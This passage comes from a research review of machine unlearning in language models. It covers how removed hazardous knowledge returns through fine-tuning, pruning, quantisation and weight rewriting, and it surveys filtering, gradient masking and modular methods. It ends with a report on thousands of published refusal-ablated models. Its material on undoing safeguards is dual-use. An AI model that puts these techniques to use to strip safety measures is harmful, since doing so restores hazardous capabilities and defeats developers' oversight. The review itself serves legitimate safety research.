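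This result is more worrying than the stitching result because the test needed only the unlearned model and some questions on the subject. It is also better evidence of suppression, since the answers could not have come from another model. But the recovery was far from complete, and on cybersecurity the same treatment added only 2 points for RMU and 4 for ELM.

### What a control has to rule out

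A higher score after an intervention counts as reversal only if the knowledge came from the unlearned model. The easiest alternative explanation to rule out is that any disturbance would have raised the score, and applying random vectors of the same size is a good test of this. Testing general ability alongside the forgotten subject reveals cases like GradDiff, where the model's general ability recovered too.

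The possibility that the intervention itself supplied the answers is harder to rule out. Feng and colleagues estimate that the optimised prompts in one earlier attack could hold about 1,500 bits of information. Getting 55% of the WMDP biology questions right takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompts could in principle have contained the answers. To show that this can happen, they overfitted a small Llama model on the test, then used seven questions to optimise a prompt on the overfitted model. Adding that prompt to the ordinary model, which had not undergone unlearning, raised its score on the whole test from 39.9% to 53.8%.

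A direction with 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, also holds about 65,000 bits, while the complete answer key for the 1,273 biology questions needs only about 2,500. A direction's small size therefore doesn't show that it lacks the answers, so we have to look at how researchers obtained it. A direction averaged over some questions and tested on others is unlikely to contain an answer key. Xiang and colleagues took a stronger precaution by using different authors, though they weakened it a little by choosing the strength on the forget set.

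The best control would apply the same treatment to a model that never had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues did something similar for fine-tuning. They trained Phi-1.5, which Microsoft released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy also rose on questions about authors it hadn't seen. The model had no suppressed knowledge to recover, so it must have picked up regularities in the test. An unlearned model would benefit from the same regularities, and a tester could mistake that gain for recovered knowledge.

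Training such a comparison model takes little compute for TOFU, but for hazardous biology it would mean pretraining a model on text that excludes the subject. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) consider this too expensive in most cases. They conclude that there is no true way to check what knowledge a model contains, because researchers can observe only its outputs.

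One proposed test uses activations to check whether a model contains knowledge of a subject. For each question about the subject, it takes the model's activation and subtracts the activation on the same question with the identifying names removed. These differences should point in similar directions if the model contains the knowledge, and scatter if it doesn't. In ten models, this separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about TOFU's invented authors every time.

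Predicting recovery after unlearning was harder. Across about 45 unlearned models, those with more scattered differences tended to recover less of the removed knowledge when Peleg and colleagues put examples in the prompt, but the correlation was only about −0.5, and its sign depended on the type of attack. A developer who wants to know whether knowledge can be recovered still has to try to recover it.

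## Experiments that restore capabilities by further training or compression

Further training is often the easiest way to bring back knowledge that unlearning has hidden. It isn't strictly the removal run in reverse, because it doesn't flip the sign of an artifact and generally doesn't return the weights to their original values. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely can sometimes restore the knowledge too, without any training text.

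### Telling recovery from learning

How quickly a model improves with further training is the main clue to whether it is recovering old knowledge or learning new facts. Ten short texts can't teach a whole field, so a model that regains most of its score in a field after training on ten probably kept much of the knowledge.

A control model that never had the knowledge shows how much of the gain from further training is new learning. Suppose unlearning lowers a score from 65 to 30, and further training raises it to 60. If the same training raises the control model from 30 to only 35, new learning probably explains about 5 of the 30 regained points. If the control model instead reaches 58, the experiment provides almost no evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning.

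When such a model is too expensive, researchers can choose training data that don't contain the answers. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues count unlearning for safety as a failure if someone can regain significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that have little or no information in common with the removed knowledge.

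### Early tests on language models

Li and colleagues found in 2024 that training on the whole forget set could undo RMU. This was weak evidence that RMU had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it, since the forget set covers that knowledge and training on it could have taught it again.

Deeb and Roger avoided that problem later the same year in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by training unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on separate ones. The 88% recovery rate compares these models with the original model after the same training, which partly accounts for what the training taught about the test. The rate doesn't show how well a model that never knew the facts would have done.

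Łucki and colleagues used even less data. They compared three altered versions of Zephyr-7B, which originally scored 64.4% on the biology part of WMDP. Two had undergone unlearning, one with RMU and the other with NPO. The third had undergone ordinary safety training with DPO to refuse questions on hazardous subjects. The table gives WMDP biology scores, with recovered shares in brackets.

| Version | Before further training | After 10 general-biology examples | After 5 examples from the forget set |
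|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 (92%) | 62.4 (94%) |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 (66%) | 47.4 (51%) |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 (80%) | 57.3 (81%) |

The general-biology examples came from the retain set, which leaves out the hazardous papers. Training on them lowered MMLU by less than 2 points. All three versions recovered fully after training on 1,000 of these examples.

The RMU result is the most convincing of the three because that model was trained on ordinary research texts. The other two were trained on multiple-choice questions, and Feng and colleagues' experiment with Phi-1.5 showed that such practice can raise scores by itself. Some of those two models' gains may therefore come from better test-taking.

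RMU was therefore no harder to undo than refusal training, which doesn't aim to remove knowledge. NPO was the hardest to undo, and Łucki and colleagues think it may change the weights more deeply. But it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1 to 52.1, so part of its resistance may come from damage to the model.

### A comparison with a model that never saw the data

In *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues ran the comparison that the language-model studies lacked. They worked with image classifiers, which can be retrained from scratch with little compute, and made them forget individual training images.

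After unlearning, the classifiers labelled about 50% of the forgotten pictures correctly. Further training on only the retained pictures raised this to nearly 100%. This happened with a wide variety of unlearning methods. A classifier that had never trained on the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%.

The retrained classifier had never seen the forgotten pictures, but it got half of them right because it could recognise many new pictures. The unlearned classifiers scored about the same before the further training, so accuracy alone would have suggested that the unlearning had worked. Further training on the retained pictures then improved the unlearned classifiers but not the retrained one, so those pictures can't have taught the missing labels. This is strong evidence that the unlearned weights still held information about the forgotten pictures.

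It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because learning a branch of biology is much more complex than a classifier memorising the label of one odd picture.

### Which texts bring knowledge back

Researchers disagree about whether unrelated text can restore knowledge, partly because they use "unrelated" differently. Łucki and colleagues' abstract describes their 10 general-biology examples as unrelated, while *Beyond Forgetting* counts such texts as relevant to the forget set and uses Wikipedia articles as its irrelevant data. In the *Beyond Forgetting* experiments, a small number of texts from the forget set or the same general field restored the lost knowledge, but up to 1,000 Wikipedia samples did not. Both studies therefore found that general-biology texts can restore lost knowledge.

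*Beyond Forgetting* tested variants of RMU. Ordinary RMU pushes the model's activations on every hazardous text toward the same target. The main variant instead adds a large multiple of a direction to the original activation. The direction can be random or correspond to a concept such as truthfulness. The researchers removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, then tried to recover it. The table shows biology scores for Zephyr-7B, which scored 63.9 before the removal.

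| Direction used for unlearning | After unlearning | After training on 5 biology samples | After training on cybersecurity samples | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 62.8 |
| Truthfulness | 29.7 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 62.8 |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5 | 29.1 | 27.6 | 63.8 |
| Refusal | 26.2 | 44.8 | 28.1 | 62.5 |

With the random direction, training on cybersecurity text restored 84% of the lost biology score. Since that text can hardly have taught the model biology, the training must have weakened a mechanism that was suppressing both subjects.

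The last column shows that ablation recovered at least 96% of the lost score in every case, so using a concept direction did not make the removal more durable, as the other three rows might suggest. One would expect this from a method that adds something to the original activation but leaves it in place. The truthfulness model may also have failed to recover after training on five biology samples simply because the training lowered its MMLU score from 54.9 to 47.4.

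Two other experiments did restore knowledge by training on text about other subjects. In the test of six public checkpoints, fine-tuning on school mathematics recovered 92% of the biology score that RMU had removed from Llama 3 8B. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, researchers used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a small open-weight model, forget scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. They then trained it on different kinds and amounts of text.

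| Amount of text, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retained data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.77% | 11.24% | 6.48% |
| 60% | 77.13% | 45.24% | 38.83% |
| 100% | 79.20% | 75.86% | 65.66% |

The amount of text matters. With 10% of the text, only the forget set seemed to restore capabilities, but with 100%, almost any text did.

But much of this recovery was probably general repair, as it was with GradDiff, because the unlearning had made the model fail at nearly everything. In a run with slightly gentler settings, the score on school mathematics problems fell from 39.6% to zero, then returned to 39.9% after the model trained on the forget set. The unlearning had probably disrupted something the model needs for every task, and the training fixed it, since the abstracts and code it trained on presumably didn't teach it school mathematics.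 A model that had never seen the forget set would presumably score well above zero on it, so the rise from zero is a poor measure of how much specific knowledge survived.

Some runs ended with higher accuracy than before unlearning. One model's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 77.6% after unlearning, then rose to 83.8% after relearning. The researchers suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may improve a model's representation of the data. A simpler possibility is that the gain came from training on the same text again. Giving the original model the same extra training would help distinguish these explanations.

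General repair can't explain the mathematics result for RMU, because that model's MMLU score fell during the fine-tuning. The result therefore still conflicts with the Wikipedia result, and the form of the text may be part of the reason. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* cites a 2026 finding that recovery may depend more on similar sentence structure than on a shared subject, and mathematics problems look more like exam questions than Wikipedia articles do. Suppression can also depend on format. A model that Łucki and colleagues trained to refuse only in chat format scored 28.7 on the biology questions in that format and 46.8 without it.

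The Wikipedia and mathematics experiments also used different base models and different versions of RMU, and may have used different amounts of training. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, a failure to recover knowledge with one unrelated dataset shouldn't count as evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### Recovery by accident

People often compress open-weight models so that they fit on smaller computers. One way is to round each weight to a coarser grid, such as one with only 16 possible values. This rounding can erase a small change made by unlearning. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.1 and unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so compression removes the change. A larger change, such as from 0.52 to 0.71, would survive because 0.71 rounds to 0.7.

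*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* cites earlier work in which compressing a model restored forgotten behaviour. In its own test on the collapsed Yi-6B model, relearning restored accuracy to 78.2%, but neither 4-bit compression nor changes to the prompt, such as adding five examples from the forget set, raised it above 0.03%.

The disagreement about whether compression restores removed capabilities is probably explained by how much the removal changed each model's weights. A developer who wants to preserve a model's other abilities will try to change the weights as little as possible, but 100 rounds of gradient ascent changed Yi-6B far more than that. Yi-6B's failure to recover doesn't show that compression is generally safe, because it is a result for one badly damaged model.

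*Pruning*, another form of compression, sets some weights to zero. Łucki and colleagues pruned weights that mattered for the hazardous text but not for general questions. This was a deliberate attack rather than ordinary compression, since they used the forget set to choose the weights. Removing 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model raised its biology score from 29.9 to 54.0, a recovered share of 70%. The shares were 31% for NPO and 62% for refusal training. A small part of each model apparently caused much of the suppression.

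Developers train some image generators to stop drawing a certain person, style or kind of content. These erased concepts can also re-emerge after further training, according to *The Illusion of Unlearning*, a 2025 study cited in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. Many people personalise image generators by training them on a few pictures of, say, a face or a pet. They could bring back an erased concept without meaning to, or even knowing it had been erased.

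### When further training fails

Some unlearned models do not recover. With the most aggressive settings in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set to zero, and training on the whole forget set raised it to just 2.1%. The removal lasted because it had destroyed the model. Accuracy on the retained data also ended at 1.8%, down from 65.5%, and the model could no longer solve school mathematics problems.

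The researchers looked for a way to predict, before any relearning, whether a model would recover. In each layer, they measured how far the average activation had moved along the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most, then averaged these distances across layers. The average was about 133 in the ruined model, compared with 10 to 12 in two versions that recovered.

No single distance threshold works for all models. A version of Qwen3 14B with a distance of 40 recovered to 77.0% accuracy, while a version of Llama 3 8B with a distance of 34 stayed near zero. A developer would have to calibrate the measure for each model, which would still require relearning tests.

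Siddiqui and colleagues found similar predictors in the weights of their image classifiers. One is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ':

distance = √(the sum of (θ'ᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² over all weights i)

If unlearning moves a two-weight model from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.4), the distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The other predictor is *linear mode connectivity*. To measure it, one mixes the two models in varying proportions, using the weights (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ' for t between 0 and 1, and checks whether the mixtures still work well. If they do, no barrier separates the models, and the unlearned model can presumably drift back towards the original during further training without first getting worse.

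Relearning is often fast, possibly because unlearning methods are designed to keep the model close to the original to protect its other abilities, so restoring the removed ones takes little further training.

### Methods that resist relearning

Siddiqui and colleagues used these findings to design a new class of unlearning methods that control where the model ends up in weight space. They report that these methods resist relearning better than earlier ones.

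*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) pursues a similar idea by making the model's weights more like those of an untrained network. The method repeatedly mixes the current weights with fresh random ones. In a simple version, each round would compute

new weights = (1 − α) × current weights + α × random weights

With α = 0.1, only about 12% of each weight's original value would remain after 20 rounds. After enough rounds, the network would be indistinguishable from an untrained one. The method therefore has to balance this step against keeping the model useful.

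The aim is to slow gradient descent by raising the *condition number*, which is typically higher in untrained networks than in trained ones. A high condition number means, roughly, that the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. If it curves 100 times more sharply along one weight than along another, a step size that exactly corrects the first weight removes only 1% of the second weight's error per step, so halving that error takes 69 steps.

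Other methods limit which weights they change. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* tested one called WAGLE, which updates only the most influential weights. On Yi-6B, it lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%. Training on unrelated data then raised accuracy only to 31.5%, recovering 7% of the lost accuracy. A milder run lowered accuracy to 37.8%, and training on half of the retained data then recovered 22% of the loss. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B recovered 16% and 21% after training on unrelated data.

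The researchers call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to be cautious. The removal also harmed performance on the retained data, where accuracy fell by 14 points in the first run and 10 in the second. They left the forget set out of the relearning data for this test, although a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

Claims that safeguards resist fine-tuning have tended to weaken when examined closely. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presented a method called TAR and at first reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The version for a 2025 conference changed this to "hundreds of steps". Łucki and colleagues describe TAR as preventing some fine-tuning attacks and having no effect on others.

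Das and Roy make a more modest claim for the method they introduced in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026). They first look for the parts of a model that a hazardous capability depends on. They pair hazardous prompts with harmless ones on the same topic and swap activations between them, one part at a time. A part matters if the harmless activation makes the model worse at the hazardous question, or if the hazardous activation makes it better at the harmless version.

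Within those parts, they find the directions that distinguish the hazardous prompts from the harmless ones. They delete these directions except where these overlap with directions used for other abilities. Finally, they train the selected weights to forget, leaving out any component of the update that would noticeably affect those other abilities.

On Qwen3 8B, Das and Roy's method lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1 to 38.9 and kept 95.8% of general performance. Gradient ascent reached a similar WMDP score, 39.8, but kept only 87.4%. Das and Roy also took models treated with several methods, all with about the same WMDP score, and trained them further on the hazardous subject. Models treated with their method generally recovered more slowly but still regained a substantial part of the capability, and they describe the recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

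Das and Roy's measurements suggest that this happens because an edit concentrated on the most important components leaves much of the capability elsewhere in the model, where later training can build on it. In Qwen3 8B, the most important 20% of components accounted for about 58% of the capability's measured effect, and the rest was spread thinly across the model. Raising the limit on edited weights from 1% to 5% removed little extra knowledge, lowering the WMDP score by only another 2.4 points, while general performance dropped from 96.1% to 91.8%.

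A delay in restoring a capability is more useful when a company offers fine-tuning as a service, because the company can limit how long customers train and can test the resulting model before releasing it to them. It is less useful when people can download the weights, because they can keep training without these checks.

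## Knowledge left out of training or kept in a removable module

Developers can control what a model learns during pretraining instead of removing knowledge afterwards. They can filter material out of the training text, so that the model never learns it and there is no edit to undo. They can also confine the material to a separate module, which they can remove to take the capability away and put back to restore it.

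### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and removed documents related to biological threats for the others. To find these documents, they first used another language model to list telltale terms from about 24,000 biology papers. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the strong filter would have dropped. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

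A model could score 46% on WMDP's biology questions just by picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also made a second test that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, while their general abilities matched those of the unfiltered model.

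They then fine-tuned the models on biology papers from the WMDP forget set. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. (This is probably the experiment behind the tenfold figure in the Singapore Consensus.)

One of those safeguards was *circuit breaking*, which, like RMU, trains a model to scramble its activations when a hazardous subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is the expected result if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

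### What filtering does not stop

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even with the abstract in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied abstracts together.

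Filtering also seems to work poorly against harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered models. They suspect that how well filtering works depends on how much precise information a behaviour requires. A model can be rude without knowing any particular fact, but it can't work out a laboratory result that appears in only a few papers if those papers were filtered out.

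Filtering leaves behind a set of rejected documents rather than a vector or module. Those documents would be close to ideal training material for someone who wanted to teach the model the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the documents.

### The cost of teaching the subject again

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is enough, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training data, and note that WMDP and its associated datasets cost over $200,000 to make. Truly hazardous material might be even harder to assemble.

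The computing power needed to restore filtered knowledge is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. In their own experiments, they trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out viral proteins. Fine-tuning the models on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but was only about $80 even for a model with 3 billion weights.

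Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with unlearning to try to increase the training needed to restore the missing knowledge. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical 20% of the training text. Throughout pretraining on the rest, they occasionally took a gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

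The model with about a billion weights needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone. Applying RMU afterwards raised this to 0.15 million, while gradient ascent during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times the figure for filtering alone. That ratio was 3 in the smallest model and grew with model size.

Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens of training in *DETER*, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood hundreds of millions. The difference is surprising, but the two experiments measured different things. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had learned its medicine mostly from educational web pages, so a little training on medical papers could improve predictions just by teaching their style. Learning to answer questions about particular facts presumably takes much longer. The 20-fold improvement is encouraging, but 2 million tokens is still very little text.

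### Selective gradient masking

Filtering works only on documents that the filter catches, and it leaves the developer without a version of the model that knows the subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with *selective gradient masking*. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject, then steers what the model learns about that subject into that part.

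In their main experiment, they tried to isolate knowledge of biology in a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 *attention heads*, the components that bring in information from other words. The next step depends on how a classifier has labelled the text.

| Training text | Parts of the model that run | Weights that change |
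|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved part | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For biology text, the training computes the gradient as usual but sets it to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. On other labelled text, the model runs without the reserved part, so the remaining weights learn to work without it. Shilov and colleagues treated 90% of the non-biology articles as unlabelled, so most of the training was ordinary. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

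Unlabelled text may contain biology that the classifier missed, but once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, this text mostly changes that part anyway. Shilov and colleagues measured how much leaks into the rest of the model, using a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they zeroed the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

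The removal of biology also held up well to fine-tuning. The model needed 350 steps on a mixture of biology and other articles to match an unfiltered model. A model whose training text had left out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science also needed 350 steps, while a model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 50.

Putting the reserved weights back would reverse the removal exactly, but in this experiment there was little to regain, because even before the zeroing the model was only about as good at biology as an ordinary model given 15% of the training. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version that reserved more neurons and let biology text change some shared weights. This raised the figure from 15% to 70% before the zeroing, but also from 1% to 12% after it. A developer who wants a useful expert model as well as a safe one therefore has to accept a less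 complete removal.

### GRAM

*Gradient-routed auxiliary modules*, or GRAM, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each subject to every layer, alongside a large shared *core*. If h is what enters this part of the layer, the output is

core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

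where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A module that is off adds nothing, so the model has to rely on what the core has learned.

In the main experiment, a batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the core only half the time. The other modules neither run nor change. A batch of general text always runs through the core and updates it. One time in five, a randomly chosen module also runs and updates, which trains the core to work with modules on or off.

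Training sometimes lets virology text change the core. In a small test, never allowing this made the model worse at general text and at the subjects it was supposed to keep, while always allowing it spread the unwanted knowledge into the core, so that switching modules off removed much less of it.

Roland and colleagues report results as *compute ratios*. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on it as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. They trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Lisp is an uncommon programming language, and the code in it stood in for a company's private code. They tested five configurations, one with every module off and four with a single module on.

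GRAM closely matched five models trained separately on text filtered for one configuration each, using a fifth of their combined training compute. Turning on all four modules at once didn't make any of them work worse, so one trained model can provide all 16 combinations. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM removed subjects much better than filtering did, with a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. Much of the unlabelled virology seems to end up in GRAM's virology module, whereas a filter lets it through to the whole model.

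To test how durable the removal was, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible in its predictions on unwanted text, lost most of its effect. Roland and colleagues give exact figures for a smaller version of the experiment that removed topics in children's stories, such as encounters with aliens.

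| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA modules on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics look high partly because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English, which every model learned from the other stories. The small models can therefore show only a modest difference between having a topic and lacking it.

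Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment on the four technical subjects at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping only virology. As the models grew, those trained with GRAM or on filtered text fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on general text. They also resisted fine-tuning better.

Some of that extra resistance comes from the design of the test. Larger models trained on more text, but the fine-tuning sample stayed the same size, so its size relative to each subject's original training text fell from about 20% for the smallest model to about 0.2% for the largest. The two largest model sizes had only one training run each, and a change in the training procedure at 5 billion weights made GRAM's virology result there unusually good. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, and they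 don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

### Restoring a module's capability

GRAM is meant to be reversible. When Roland and colleagues raised a module's multiplier m from 0 to 1, the model's ability in that subject rose smoothly to about the level of an ordinary model, and its performance on general text didn't change. In virology, the model reached a compute ratio of about 0.98. Restoring an ability this way requires no training, no data on the subject and no search for a direction.

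A developer who publishes a GRAM model must delete the unwanted modules from the file, because anyone who downloads the model can switch disabled modules back on. Once the modules are deleted, an outsider has only the core and has to teach it the subject much as they would teach a filtered model.

The modules are small enough to leak easily. Each one in the 800-million-weight model has 49 million weights, or about 100 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. A leaked module would restore the capability at once, because it would have been trained with the same core that was published, so it matters who holds the modules. Filtering the training data doesn't carry this risk unless the developer also keeps an unfiltered model.

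### Does missing information guarantee slow recovery?

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model that lacks some information isn't necessarily slow to acquire it. They measure information as *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help you predict another. A filtered model can have zero mutual information with the text the developer left out, and its outputs can have zero mutual information with the right answers, yet it may still learn the task in a single step.

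Their example is a model with one weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model answers ax. If a = 0, the model answers 0 every time, so its answers reveal nothing. The weight could simply have started at 0 and stayed there because the training text never included this task. The loss is

(a − 1)²/2

and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves a to 1, after which every answer is right.

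A slightly bigger model shows that gradient descent can also fail to teach a model what it lacks, depending on the starting weights. Suppose the model answers abx for input x, where a and b are its weights. It answers 0 to everything when (a, b) is either (0, 1) or (0, 0). From (0, 1), one step leads to (1, 1), where every answer is correct. From (0, 0), gradient descent never changes the weights, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, which is zero.

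These examples are enough to refute a guarantee, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly a real model would learn biology. The toy task has a single rule that one training example reveals completely, whereas a scientific field contains many separate facts, and the training text has to supply each one that the model can't infer. The examples also strengthen the case for control models in relearning tests.

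Rosati and colleagues also tested the two *Deep Ignorance* models. A model's weights can often be rewritten so that the model gives exactly the same outputs but responds differently to training. They rewrote the strongly filtered model's weights so that it would learn faster and the unfiltered model's so that it would learn more slowly. They then trained all four versions on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps and tested them on the remaining 100.

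| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rewriting completely closed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the weights are written, and that filtering itself may add little or no resistance.

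That claim goes well beyond the evidence. A model can do well on training questions by memorising their answers, so the held-out questions are a better test of knowledge. On those, the rewriting closed only about 59% of the gap. The gain of 8.7 points, or about nine questions, is an average over three runs that differed only in the order of the training questions.

Even the held-out scores may be a poor measure of biology knowledge. Rosati and colleagues used the full set of WMDP questions, including those O'Brien and colleagues had dropped for being guessable. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, about what the filtered model scored on the held-out questions before rewriting. Some of the improvement could come from the model learning such tricks faster.

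The comparison is also lopsided because they never rewrote the unfiltered model to learn faster. Rosati and colleagues argue that a guarantee has to hold for the fastest-learning version of a model. By the same reasoning, one should compare the fastest-learning versions of the filtered and unfiltered models, and the gap might well reappear. The training in this comparison was also short and used quiz questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on hundreds of millions of tokens of scientific papers. The results cover one pair of models and one simple form of gradient descent.

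The result for the slowed-down unfiltered model is perhaps more important. That model had seen all the biology text and, before fine-tuning, gave the same outputs as the ordinary unfiltered model, but during fine-tuning it learned more slowly than the filtered model. Slow relearning is poor evidence that knowledge is absent unless the tester has also tried rewriting the weights. In a separate test on a very small language model that had unlearned a classification task, rewriting the weights cut relearning from 280 steps to 25, though Rosati and colleagues ran that comparison only once.

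O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. In their original paper, they claimed substantial resistance to the attacks they tried but did not guarantee it. To find out how much of that resistance comes from filtering, someone would have to rewrite both models to learn as fast as possible and then repeat the long fine-tuning on scientific papers.

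## Released models and the handling of removal tools

Refusal ablation has spread well beyond research, and people have published thousands of models with refusal removed. These models give some idea of what happens when a removal technique becomes easy to use. They are less informative about unlearning, which leaves behind vectors, datasets and old checkpoints that someone has to store, publish or delete. The care those artifacts need depends largely on whether the original model is already public.

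### Published models without refusal

In May 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed over 6,000 models with refusal ablated, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures are from WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR. Ablated models outnumbered those whose safeguards had been removed in other ways. New tools automate ablation, so it no longer takes an expert and can be done in minutes. Large models are harder to edit, but by July 2026 researchers had removed refusals from one with a trillion weights.

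Other counts aren't directly comparable. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with any of several labels for missing safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608 repositories, online folders that usually hold one model each, by September 2025. The lower figure in 2026 probably doesn't mean that the number fell, because the earlier search used 18 terms, including "roleplay", which could also describe a harmless storytelling model. The earlier search also counted repackaged copies separately, and more than half of the repositories used a file format designed for home computers.

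Those 8,608 repositories made up less than half a percent of the models on the site. People had downloaded them about 43 million times, not much more than the 38 million downloads of a single ordinary Qwen model. Downloads overstate the number of users, because someone who rents a new server for each run has to download the model again. The 20 most popular of the 1,303 accounts that hosted such models supplied 86% of the downloads.

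*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 of these modified models on 50 unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation and help with crimes. The models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its judgments of whether the model had complied matched a human grader's 99.7% of the time.

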